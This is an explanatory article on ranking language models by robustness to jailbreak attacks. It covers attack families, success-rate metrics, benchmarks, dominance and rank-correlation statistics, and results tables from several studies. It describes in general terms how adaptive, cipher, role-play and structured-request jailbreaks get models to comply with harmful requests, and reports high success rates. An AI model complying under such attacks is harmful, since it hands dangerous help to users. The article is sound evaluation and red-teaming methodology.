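# Can language models be ranked by robustness across different jailbreak attacks?

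## Jailbreak attacks, success rates and the table behind a ranking

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written request, or prompt. Developers train most public models to refuse some requests, such as for help building a weapon, and many add filters that block dangerous text in prompts or replies. A jailbreak attack rewords a harmful request, embeds it in other text or adds to it so that a model complies with what it would otherwise refuse. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes that jailbreaks vary in severity, from those that unlock only minor misbehaviour to those that unlock a wide range of harmful output.

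Researchers, companies and public bodies measure how well models withstand such attacks, and they often use the results to rank the models from most to least robust. The ranking summarizes a table with one row per model and one column per attack, so its meaning depends on how the testers filled in that table.

### Attack families

An attack family is a group of attacks that work in the same way. The main ones are these:

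- Fixed templates surround the request with ready-made text, for instance a role for the model to play.
- Encodings put the request into a cipher or some other notation that the model can read but that its safety training may not cover.
- Translation moves the request into a language for which the developer had little training data.
- Persuasion rephrases the request so that it looks legitimate.
- Multi-turn conversation approaches the harmful goal over several messages.
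- Adaptive search tries a prompt, looks at the response and revises the prompt, again and again. Another language model or an optimisation algorithm usually does the revising.

A tester can write a fixed attack once and send the same text to every model. That makes results easy to repeat and compare, but once the text is public, a developer can train against it. In an adaptive attack, each prompt depends on the model's last reply, so two models face different prompts produced by the same procedure. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) argue that testers should evaluate a defence with attacks tailored to it. They note that prompts developed against an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. A high robustness score against fixed attacks is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since a determined attacker would keep trying after the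 first refusal.

### From a harmful request to a percentage

A test starts with a list of harmful requests. The attack turns each request, or goal, G into a prompt P. The target model returns a response, LLM(P), and a judge decides whether that response fulfils the harmful goal. In the notation of Chao and colleagues, the attacker is looking for a prompt P such that

JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = true.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of harmful requests on which the judge labels the attack successful. The robustness score is 100 minus that percentage, so a safer model has a lower ASR and a higher robustness score. If an attack works on 25 of 100 requests, the ASR is 25% and the robustness score is 75.

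The judge can be a person, a rule (such as checking the reply for a stock refusal phrase) or a model. People are slow and expensive, so most large tests use a model. For JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with three experts' labels for 200 prompts and responses, and chose Meta's Llama-3-70B with an instruction written for the task. Any judge makes mistakes, and these can change how the tested models rank.

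A success rate also needs a threat model, which specifies who attacks, for what goals, and with what access, effort and number of attempts. Access matters because a black-box attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs, whereas a white-box attacker can also inspect its internals. The same model can score well under one threat model and badly under another.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tests two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, against four families of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An open-source toolkit, HackAgent, runs an attacker model against the target and scores the result. A table of success rates by model and attack family would have two rows and four columns, with each cell based on thousands of requests.

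### Standard test sets

Early jailbreak papers mostly used their own tests. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* links this practice to the near-perfect success rates that many of them reported. Researchers chose both the forbidden requests and the scoring method, and common scoring methods rated attacks as far more effective than human readers did. Part of the reason is that attacks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so it stops refusing but gives much worse answers.

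Several groups have tried to create a standard benchmark. AdvBench, from 2023, is a collection of harmful requests. HarmBench followed in 2024 with shared implementations of attacks and defences and a wider range of topics, including copyright infringement. JailbreakBench, released the same year by Chao and colleagues, has 100 harmful behaviours, of which 18 come from AdvBench, 27 come from HarmBench and a related competition, and 55 are new. It also includes an archive of attack prompts, a public leaderboard and 100 harmless requests on matching topics, which show whether a model seems robust only because it refuses nearly everything. StrongREJECT has requests for specific harmful information and an automatic judge that grades how useful the answers are.

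Stanford AIMS Lab's *JailbreakBench* entry in a database of measurements marks the benchmark as saturated, which usually means that models score so close to the limit that the test barely separates them. StrongREJECT, by contrast, was still in use for GPT-5.2, and Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* quotes a score of 0.878 for the Instant version from OpenAI's documentation.

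### Who uses the rankings

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) introduced a testing platform of the same name from the Qatar Computing Research Institute. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosted nearly a million of them at the time. The platform is meant for organisations that must pick a model but lack the staff or expertise to test the candidates, and for governments that want to check a model's compliance with regulation before anyone deploys it.

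Developers report jailbreak results when they release a model, often in a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and known risks. They usually compare the results with those of their previous model. OpenAI, for example, reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The research nonprofit FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that such figures show improvement but not how a model compares with its competitors. It therefore ranks four models from different developers under identical conditions. It suggests that governments could require models to meet a shared minimum standard for public procurement and spend limited testing budgets on the models that need the most scrutiny.

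The industry consortium MLCommons has built jailbreak tests for auditors into a management system that organisations run in cycles. The tester first grades the AI system's safety under ordinary use, then applies publicly known attacks and reports the difference as a "Resilience Gap", both overall and for each type of hazard. All 39 models that MLCommons tested did worse under attack. Cisco (2026), which sells security products and runs its own leaderboard, advises organisations to publish the ASR for each attack family at every model release and to hold back a deployment when results get worse on the attack procedures that matter most.

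These users need different things. A developer checking a new version against the old one needs to order two rows. A regulator with a pass mark needs only a threshold for each column and doesn't have to order the models. A buyer comparing a dozen models needs the complete ranking that a leaderboard is meant to provide, and this use requires the most from the data.

### Six models, three attacks

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on the Qatar platform, evaluated 121 models on 46 tests of safety, security and privacy. Three of the tests concern jailbreaks, and the paper gives detailed results on them for twenty models. The table below shows robustness scores for six of those twenty, ordered by published overall score.

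| Model | Published overall score | PAIR | Jailbroken | Cipher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 90.21 | 75.00 | 98.82 | 96.80 |
| Grok 4.1 | 78.07 | 38.00 | 99.10 | 97.12 |
| Grok 4 | 73.17 | 23.00 | 96.77 | 99.72 |
| Claude-3.5 | 70.54 | 41.00 | 99.07 | 71.55 |
| Gemini 3 | 70.35 | 20.00 | 94.90 | 96.15 |
| Grok 3 | 47.36 | 0.00 | 68.41 | 73.67 |

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) is the only adaptive attack of the three. According to aiXamine's *PAIR* page, an attacker model rewrites the harmful request, an evaluation model scores the target's response, and the attacker uses that score to revise the prompt. This repeats until the target gives an unsafe answer or the number of rounds reaches a limit. A model's benchmark score is the percentage of requests for which it refused every variation. Grok 3 scored zero, which means the attack succeeded on every request in the test.

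Jailbroken consists mainly of fixed templates and encodings. aiXamine's *Jailbroken* page names two weaknesses that these attacks exploit. The first is a conflict between giving an informative answer and following safety constraints. The second is that safety training does not cover everything the model can do, so a model can interpret a disguised request without identifying it as one to refuse. Cipher focuses on the second weakness and puts the conversation into several kinds of code. The judge then reads a deciphered version of each response, according to aiXamine's *Cipher* page.

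For Jailbroken and Cipher, the score is the share of all responses that the judge considers safe. Under PAIR, a model fails a request if any one of many variations succeeds, whereas a successful Jailbroken technique counts against it only for that single response. Suppose every request is tried once with each of the ten categories of technique that Deniz and colleagues list for Jailbroken. Claude-3.5's score of 99.07 then means that 0.93% of its responses were unsafe. In the worst case, those responses all came from different requests, and the model withstood all ten attempts on only 90.7% of requests. For Grok 3, which scored 68.41, that share could be zero. Some of the contrast between the PAIR column and its neighbours may therefore come from the scoring rather than the attacks.

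All three tests draw on AdvBench, which has 522 requests according to aiXamine's documentation, but PAIR probably used fewer. Nineteen of the twenty published PAIR scores are whole numbers, which 522 requests would rarely produce, and the exception, 11.11, matches 11 out of 99. This suggests a sample of about 100 requests, though Deniz and colleagues don't state the size. If so, Grok 4's lead over Gemini 3 on PAIR, 23 to 20, is a difference of about three requests. On Jailbroken, the 0.03-point gap between Grok 4.1 and Claude-3.5 would be about two responses out of more than five thousand.

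The judge is GPT-oss-120B, an openly downloadable OpenAI model that Deniz and colleagues use for any test without its own judge. They rescored the full set of tests with a second judge, Google's Gemma3-27B, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.985. That is reassuring about the platform in general, but the figure pools nine areas, from factual accuracy to privacy. The scores could match that closely overall and still differ by a few points in a single jailbreak column, which would be enough to change the order of some rows in this table.

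The threat model is black-box. The attacker may send unlimited queries but knows nothing about the model's internals or the provider's hidden instructions. However, the tests sent each prompt to each model only once, with the model's random variation switched off, so the two fixed columns describe an attacker who never retries. The providers' content filters stayed on, so each row describes the model and filters together, as a customer would encounter them, and can't show how much of the robustness comes from the model itself. All prompts were in English, and none of the columns covers an attack spread over a long conversation.

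The row labels are the paper's short names, and all six stand for small or fast variants: GPT-5 is GPT-5 mini, Claude-3.5 is Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 3 is Grok 3 mini, Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 are the "fast" versions, and Gemini 3 is a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. These models were last tested in November and December 2025, and newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, have appeared since. The table is useful here as a worked example with real numbers small enough to check by hand, not as a basis for choosing a model.

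The published overall score is the unweighted mean of the three attack columns. Claude-3.5 and Gemini 3 have nearly the same overall score, at 70.54 and 70.35, but Claude-3.5 scores twice as high on PAIR and almost 25 points lower on Cipher. Whether the mean is the right aggregation rule (the procedure for turning several results into one ranking) is a matter of choice.

Deniz and colleagues themselves warn that resistance to one style of jailbreak offers almost no guarantee of resistance to another. They base this on the gap between a model's best and worst categories within a test, which averages 47.0 points for jailbreaks, the widest of their nine areas. But a ranking is unreliable only if different attacks put the models in different orders, and the gap doesn't show whether they do. If one kind of attack took 47 points off every model, their order would stay the same.

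In this table, different models come first on different attacks. GPT-5 comes first on PAIR, Grok 4.1 on Jailbroken and Grok 4 on Cipher. Averaging the three columns still produces a ranking, but it would do so for any three columns of numbers, even unrelated ones. The ranking is therefore no evidence that the attacks agree, and we have to check the columns themselves to see whether they jointly support one order of the models.

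## What it means for one model to be more robust than another

In the six-model table, GPT-5 leads Grok 4.1 by 37 points on PAIR but trails it by about a third of a point on each of the other two attacks. Most readers would still call GPT-5 more robust, and it has the better published average. Someone who counted the attacks on which each model does better would pick Grok 4.1. These readers disagree about what "more robust" means, and it could stand for at least four claims.

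### Four claims behind a ranking

- Dominance: model A is at least as robust as model B against every attack tested, and more robust against at least one.
- Full agreement: every attack puts all the models in the same order.
- Order by rule: some defensible procedure, such as averaging the columns, turns the table into a ranking.
- Common cause: one underlying trait, such as general robustness, produces the scores against all the attacks.

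If every column ranks the models in the same order, one model in each pair dominates the other, because it ranks higher in every column. Conversely, if one model in each pair dominates the other, every column must rank the models in the same order, ties aside. Knowing only that one model dominates another implies much less, because the columns could still rank the other models in any order.

A ranking produced by a rule such as averaging is the weakest claim about robustness, because the rule ranks the models whether or not the attacks agree. If all attacks rank the models the same way, the choice of rule doesn't matter, as long as the rule never ranks a model above one that dominates it.

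A common trait would make rankings under different attacks agree fully only if each score rose with the trait and nothing else affected it. Real scores also depend on chance and on defences that work against only one attack, so a common trait could exist even if the rankings disagree. Full agreement wouldn't prove that a common trait exists, either. Developers with large safety budgets might train their models against jailbreak templates and separately build filters for encoded text. Their models would then rank high against both attacks because of two different defences.

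### Dominance in the six-model table

Dominance orders seven of the 15 pairs among the six models. GPT-5, Grok 4.1 and Grok 4 each dominate Gemini 3, and all four dominate Grok 3. Grok 4, for example, beats Gemini 3 by 23.00 to 20.00 on PAIR, 96.77 to 94.90 on Jailbroken and 99.72 to 96.15 on Cipher.

The other eight pairs are incomparable, which means each model does better than the other on at least one attack. GPT-5 and Grok 4.1 are one such pair. Claude-3.5 is incomparable with all five other models, even Grok 3, which scores 41 points lower on PAIR and 31 points lower on Jailbroken but 2 points higher on Cipher.

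Two models can be incomparable without being equally robust. A model that dominates another does better on any weighted average that gives every attack some weight. For an incomparable pair, the result depends on the weights, though sometimes only extreme weights change it. Grok 4.1 can overtake GPT-5 only if PAIR counts for less than 1% of the total. The order of Claude-3.5 and Gemini 3 is far more sensitive. Gemini 3 moves ahead if the weight of Cipher rises from a third to 34% and the rest is split evenly among the other attacks.

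Dominance gives a partial order, an ordering that may leave some pairs of models unranked. If A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C. A linear extension is a full ranking that keeps every dominance relation and also orders the remaining pairs. At least one always exists, because we can rank any undominated model first, remove it from the table, and repeat with the models that are left.

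Of the 720 possible rankings of the six models, 36 are consistent with this partial order, including the published ranking. GPT-5, Grok 4.1 and Grok 4 can appear in any of six orders, with Gemini 3 below them and Grok 3 below Gemini 3. Claude-3.5 can take any of the six positions, from first to last. Grok 3 can only be last or second to last, so the table narrows down the bottom of the ranking more than the top.

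Deniz and colleagues also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 96.00 on PAIR, 99.52 on Jailbroken and 99.88 on Cipher. It dominates all six models in the table, so adding it would raise the count to 13 ordered pairs out of 21.

### Dominance by chance

Seven ordered pairs out of 15 may sound like substantial agreement, but some dominance would appear even if the attacks had nothing in common. Suppose each of k attacks ordered two models by an independent coin toss. The probability that every attack favours A is (1/2)^k, and the same goes for B, so the probability that one of them dominates is

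2 × (1/2)^k = 2^(1−k).

If three attacks each ordered a pair of models by coin toss, one model would dominate the other with probability 1/4, so 15 pairs would produce 3.75 dominance relations on average. The table has seven, but most of this apparent agreement between attacks comes from one weak model, Grok 3, which is involved in four of them. Without Grok 3, dominance orders 3 of the remaining 10 pairs, close to the 2.5 expected by chance.

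For thirty attacks, the probability that one model dominates the other by chance is about two in a billion. Dominance in a suite that large is therefore strong evidence of a real difference, as long as the attacks are reasonably independent. Thirty variations on one template would behave almost like a single attack, and with a single attack one model always dominates unless the two tie.

Dominance also becomes rarer as a suite grows. Adding an attack can break one model's dominance over another, but it can't create dominance between incomparable models, because each still beats the other on at least one attack. If A is more robust than B and wins on each attack with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it would dominate B 73% of the time with three attacks but only 4% of the time with thirty. A lack of dominance in a large suite is therefore weak evidence against a real difference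 in robustness.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models against 30 published attacks, using the same requests and the same judge. GPT-3.5-Turbo's attack success rate (ASR) never fell below 50%. GPT-OSS-120B's ASR was below 20% on 25 attacks, including 15 on which it was 0%. Its highest ASR was 82%, on an attack that succeeded against GPT-3.5-Turbo every time. GPT-OSS-120B was therefore more robust on at least 26 of the 30 attacks. Thirty coin tosses would produce a split at least that lopsided about six times in 100,000, so this is strong evidence that GPT-OSS-120B is the more robust model, whether or not it also did better on the other four attacks.

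GPT-5.1 and GPT-4 are clearly incomparable in the same experiment, although GPT-5.1 is much newer. Against attacks that generate many random variants of a prompt, GPT-5.1 had a mean ASR of 50.9% and GPT-4 had 45.0%. Against attacks that use the model's replies to refine the prompt, GPT-5.1 had 26.8% and GPT-4 had 71.5%. Each model must therefore have done better than the other on at least one attack, so neither dominates.

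### Sampling error

So far the scores have counted as exact. A success rate measured on n requests is an estimate, and another set of similar requests would give a somewhat different figure. If the true rate is p, the standard error, which is the typical size of that variation, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

If an attack succeeds on 30 of 100 prompts against model A and 40 of 100 against model B, the standard errors of the two success rates are 4.6 and 4.9 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, 6.7 points. The gap of 10 points is 1.5 standard errors, short of the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require for significance at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from B being 3 points more robust to A being 23 points more robust. If the true rates were 30% and 40%, a tester would need about 350 prompts per model to have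 an 80% chance of a significant result. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, uses an equivalent test for its overall comparisons.

The simple formula fails at the extremes. Grok 3's ASR on PAIR was 100%, which gives a standard error of zero, as if roughly 100 requests had settled the matter. For this reason *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on randomness in jailbreak tests, prefers the Wilson interval:

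[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is now the observed rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 100 successes in 100 attempts, it runs from 96.3% to 100%.

Testers can learn more from the same data when both models face the same prompts. They can then use McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts on which the two models had different results. In the example above, suppose 28 prompts broke both models, 2 broke only A and 12 broke only B. The difference between 2 and 12 is statistically significant. If instead 12 prompts broke both, 18 broke only A and 28 broke only B, the totals are still 30 and 40, but the difference is not significant. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a leaderboard publishes only percentages.

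Sampling error matters for dominance because a tiny gap on one attack can determine whether one model dominates another. Suppose PAIR used about 100 requests and Cipher about 2,100 responses, as 522 requests in four categories would give. Grok 4's three-point lead over Gemini 3 on PAIR is then about half a standard error. On Cipher, GPT-5 leads Gemini 3 by 1.1 standard errors and Grok 4.1 leads it by 1.7. None of these leads is significant, so all three dominance relations over Gemini 3 are in doubt, and only the four over Grok 3 are secure.

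GPT-5's small deficits against Grok 4.1 are both within sampling error, so GPT-5 might turn out to dominate in a larger test. These calculations are rough because they treat several responses to the same request as independent.

The standard error also doesn't cover everything that could change a score. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) list seven sources of variation: the classification of attacks, the attacks chosen from it, the prompts, the tested systems, the automatic judge, the human labellers and the grading procedure. They also note that their prompts are not a random sample of each type of harm, although the formula for the standard error assumes they are.

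### Seven models and 21 comparisons

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven open-weight models in November 2026. They ran 250 prompts once on each model, 50 from each of five families. One family consisted of undisguised harmful requests. The table below gives the percentage of prompts that succeeded, so lower numbers here are safer.

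| Model | Direct | Roleplay | Hypothetical | Override | Obfuscation | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | 46 | 62 | 94 | 36 | 72 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 2 | 82 | 6 | 60 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 6 | 66 | 8 | 62 | 29.2 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0 | 14 | 56 | 4 | 56 | 26.0 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0 | 6 | 32 | 0 | 62 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 6 | 26 | 0 | 60 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 64 | 17.2 |

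Overall rates differed significantly at the 5% level for 14 of the 21 pairs of models. Niloy and Rahaman did not correct for multiple comparisons because they regarded the study as exploratory. At that level, 21 comparisons between equally robust models would produce about one false positive on average. A leaderboard of 121 equally robust models, which has 7,260 pairs, would produce an average of 363.

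The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies it to ten models that screen prompts for harmful content, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0011 for the 45 pairs. Seven models form 21 pairs, so their threshold is 0.0024. In a two-proportion test on Niloy and Rahaman's overall rates, 9 pairs differ significantly at that threshold, compared with 14 at 0.05.

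Dominance also orders 9 of the 21 pairs, and six of these are among the 9 whose averages differ significantly after correction. All six include Mistral-7B, which did worst against every attack family. The other three significant differences are between Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, but neither model in any of these pairs dominates the other. Llama-3.1-8B dominates both Phi-4-14B and Qwen2.5-7B, and Phi-4-14B dominates Qwen2.5-7B, but none of these differences in average is significant after correction. A significant difference in the average therefore doesn't imply a consistent difference across attacks, or vice versa.

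The percentages also depend heavily on the judge, Phi-4-14B, which was one of the seven models tested. It counted partial help as success and rated only 2.6% of all responses fully harmful. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet validated it against human labels, and in a preliminary check a non-expert labeller found much lower rates of harm. A second judge, which looked for stock refusal phrases, ranked Llama-3.1-8B as the least robust model, with an ASR of 40.8% compared with 18.4% under Phi-4-14B. This was partly because its phrase list contained only straight apostrophes, so it counted refusals with curly ones as successful attacks, a mistake that correcting for sampling error would not catch.

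### Tiers instead of ranks

When tests can't separate neighbouring models, a leaderboard can report tiers, but the boundaries are hard to draw. After correction, Gemma2-9B does not differ significantly from Llama-3-8B or Llama-3.2-3B, but those two differ significantly from each other. Gemma2-9B could therefore share a tier with either one, but not with both. The only clear boundary in this study is the 31-point gap above Mistral-7B.

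FAR.AI's leaderboard shows a clearer gap between models. For its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on four models. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five risk domains. They found 63 universal combinations for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and described the result as two tiers. The Wilson intervals for the share of universal combinations are about 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok 4.5, 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0% to 0.4% for each of the other two. The data therefore support ranking Gemini 3.1 Pro as more robust than Grok 4.5, but they don't support an order between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

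Even successive versions of one model can be incomparable when they are compared across risk domains instead of attacks. When experts chose the combinations, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5 had a similar or greater number in the other four domains.

MLCommons fixes its grades in advance. A system earns "Excellent" if at most 0.1% of its responses break the safety standard. The other four grades depend on how its rate compares with that of a reference system: "Very Good" is up to half the reference rate, "Good" is between half and one and a half times, "Fair" is up to three times, and "Poor" is anything higher. These ranges are wide enough that some errors don't change a system's grade. After testing, Maple and colleagues discovered that one of the eight systems had helped to write the prompts for one attack,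 which may have made that system look worse. They calculated that removing the attack would not change its grade. But a small error could still change the grade of a system close to a boundary.

Tiers are also more stable than ranks when users disagree about what matters. Deniz and colleagues recalculated their leaderboard with 10,000 random sets of weights for its nine areas. One of the four models that led under equal weights came first in 82% of the recalculations, but eight models came first at least once.

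## How far attacks and benchmarks agree on the order

Dominance requires the same order under every attack, so one exception among thirty leaves two models unranked. A rank correlation measures partial agreement by comparing how two or more tests order the same models. It doesn't use the scores themselves, so it works even when one test counts refusals and another rates harm.

### Three measures

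Suppose two attacks each rank n models, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Tied models share the average of the ranks they occupy, and ρ is then the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

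Kendall's tau counts pairs of models. If the two attacks put C pairs in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

A τ of 0.6 means that the attacks agree on 80% of the pairs and disagree on 20%.

Kendall's W handles any number of attacks at once. Each of m attacks ranks the models, and each model's ranks are added up. If S is the sum of the squared deviations of these totals from their mean, then

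W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

W is 1 if all the attacks give the same order and 0 if every model has the same total. These are the ranks in the six-model table, with 1 for the most robust model.

| Model | PAIR | Jailbroken | Cipher | Rank total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Grok 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Claude-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
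| Grok 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 |

The PAIR and Jailbroken rankings differ only in GPT-5 and Grok 4.1, which each move two places. Σd² is therefore 8, and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 48/210 = 0.77. Three of the 15 pairs of models are reversed, so Kendall's τ = (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. The Cipher ranking correlates only weakly with the other two, with a ρ of 0.09 for PAIR and 0.20 for Jailbroken. For the three attacks together, S is 89.5 and Kendall's W is 1,074/1,890 = 0.57.

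That figure sounds like more agreement than there is. Unrelated rankings don't give a W of zero. They give 1/m on average, which is 0.33 for three attacks. A more intuitive number is the average of ρ over all pairs of attacks, which follows directly from W:

average ρ = (mW − 1)/(m − 1).

Here it is 0.35. Three unrelated attacks on six models would produce a W of 0.57 or higher more than 10% of the time.

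W also depends heavily on which models are in the table. It rises to 0.82 without Claude-3.5, which does well on two attacks and worst on the third, and falls to 0.42 without Grok 3. The same is true of the seven open-weight models in the previous section. Their W across the five prompt families, corrected for ties, is 0.57, but it drops to 0.27 without Mistral-7B, which came last in every column. Five unrelated rankings would give a W of 0.20 on average, so there is little agreement on the order of the other six models.

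Ranks also count a gap of 0.03 points the same as a gap of 30. GPT-5, Grok 4.1 and Claude-3.5 are within 0.28 points of each other on Jailbroken. Counting them as tied there would raise the correlation between PAIR and Jailbroken from 0.77 to 0.94. A low correlation can therefore mean that different models resist each attack better, or only that one of the attacks barely separates the models.

### Thirty attacks and thirteen attacks

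Jailbreak Foundry, the 30-attack comparison of ten models, controls more variables than most studies. Fang and colleagues used AI agents to turn published attacks into working code, checked each attack against a result from its original paper, and then ran all of them on AdvBench requests with GPT-4o as the judge. In those checks, the reproduced success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points higher than the originals, but individual attacks ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher. These differences affect ranks less than scores, because an implementation that is equally weak against every model doesn't change their order.

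The attacks agree on which models are most and least robust. GPT-OSS-120B had a mean attack success rate of 9.13%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had one of 78.8%. GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B were nearly as weak as GPT-3.5-Turbo, at 74.5% and 71.4%. Even so, two attacks succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B more than half the time. Both hide the harmful request inside a longer task, such as analysing a report.

GPT-5.1's mean ASR was 29.5%, but results varied widely by attack. Six attacks never succeeded, and one succeeded 94% of the time. The latter never worked on GPT-OSS-120B and always worked on Qwen3-14B. Attacks that present a request as code, a query or another structured document succeeded on average 65.2% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 2.1% of the time against GPT-OSS-120B. Fang and colleagues suggest that commercial assistants are more vulnerable to such attacks because developers train them to handle structured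 requests reliably.

A second comparison allows an exact calculation. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attacks against ten models released between 2023 and 2025, mainly with requests from HarmBench. The attacks include persuasion, ciphers, translation, multi-turn conversation and several kinds of automated search. The table below summarizes the 130 success rates. Rank 1 is again the most robust.

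| Model | Mean ASR (%) | Highest ASR (%) | Average rank | Best and worst rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o1-mini | 16.8 | 68.5 | 1.9 | 1–4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.2 | 79.5 | 3.0 | 1–8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.6 | 64.0 | 3.1 | 1–7 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 35.1 | 73.0 | 5.2 | 1–9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.6 | 97.0 | 5.0 | 2–9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6 | 96.0 | 7.1 | 4–10 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 59.2 | 95.0 | 7.1 | 2–10 |
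| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.6 | 99.0 | 7.8 | 5–10 |
| Qwen3-235B | 61.8 | 95.0 | 7.4 | 4–10 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.9 | 91.0 | 7.5 | 3–10 |

W for the full set of results is 0.53. This is slightly lower than in the six-model table but is much stronger evidence of agreement, because 13 unrelated rankings would give an average W of only 0.08. The average ρ between two attacks is 0.49. If the attacks were unrelated, a W this high would occur far less than once in a million tries. Some of the attacks resemble each other, so the true odds are less extreme.

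Dominance shows less agreement, ordering only six of the 45 pairs. o1-mini dominates the five models at the bottom of the table, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet dominates Qwen3-235B. Six is still far more than the roughly 0.01 pairs expected from coin tosses, and several other pairs narrowly miss dominance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet does better than Mistral-7B on twelve attacks and slightly worse on the thirteenth (26.5% against 26.0%). Gemini 2.0 Flash does better than DeepSeek-V3 on all but one attack, where it does slightly worse (54.5% against 54.0%). All the rates are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 requests for each model and attack, so a single request probably prevented dominance in each of these two cases.

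The agreement comes almost entirely from the difference between the top and bottom halves of the table. A model in the top half did better than a model in the bottom half in about 88% of the individual comparisons. Within the bottom half, W is 0.02, well below the chance average of 0.08. These five models have means within about five points of each other, so there is little reason to expect the attacks to order them consistently. A leaderboard would still rank them six to ten, but the data contain essentially no information about their order. In the top half, W is 0.30, largely because o1-mini does well almost everywhere.

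A ranking based on one attack is therefore a poor guide to a ranking based on another, but the average over many attacks can be much more stable. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how well an average over m tests would correlate with an average over m similar tests:

reliability = m × average ρ / (1 + (m − 1) × average ρ).

With 13 attacks and an average ρ of 0.49, the result is about 0.93. This assumes that the next 13 attacks come from the same mix as the first 13, so it might not hold for a new kind of attack or a set of mostly multi-turn attacks. The estimate covers all ten models together, so it doesn't show that the order of the bottom five is reliable.

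### Why one model moves and the others don't

Some of the disagreement is sampling error. With 200 requests, the standard error of a 50% success rate is 3.5 points, which is enough to change the order of models with similar scores. Sampling error can't explain why Qwen2.5-Max scored 0% on two attacks and 73% on another.

Defences are a better explanation. Xu and colleagues reran the attacks on Llama-3-8B with LlamaGuard, a separate model that screens prompts for harmful content. They measured the relative reduction in the success rate,

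(α − α_d)/α,

where α is the rate without the defence and α_d the rate with it. LlamaGuard stopped every successful prompt from LLM-Adaptive, an attack that optimises part of the prompt by computer search. It stopped none of the successes of PAIR. Without the filter, Llama-3-8B ranks ninth of ten against LLM-Adaptive and third against PAIR. A reduction of 100% would take it to a tie for first against LLM-Adaptive and leave it exactly where it was against PAIR. The underlying model would be the same throughout.

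Additional training can be just as selective. In the same experiment, a training method called CircuitBreaker cut the success of a cipher attack on Llama-3-8B by 100%, but it cut the success of a multi-turn attack by only 24% and a code-based attack by 29%.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 models with at most five billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They used 12 attacks and 70 harmful questions, and repeated each experiment five times. Models trained on more data were more robust against simple attacks but not against advanced ones. Adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model to refuse attack prompts, helped against attacks similar to those in the training data but much less against a multi-turn attack. Using more training data or adversarial training would therefore raise a model's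 rank for some attacks but not others.

Some models may also resist an attack because they are too weak to understand it. Weakness doesn't protect models in general, since 37.3% of the small models complied with more than half of the direct requests. But a cipher attack works only if the model can read the cipher. In the 13-attack comparison, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the second-lowest success rate against a cipher attack, at 9.5%, although it was the least robust model against three other attacks. The rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a far more capable model, was 42.5%. Capability doesn't fully explain these results, and the explanation may differ from model to model, because the rate for Mistral-7B was 68% even though it is probably hardly better at reading ciphers than GPT-3.5-Turbo.

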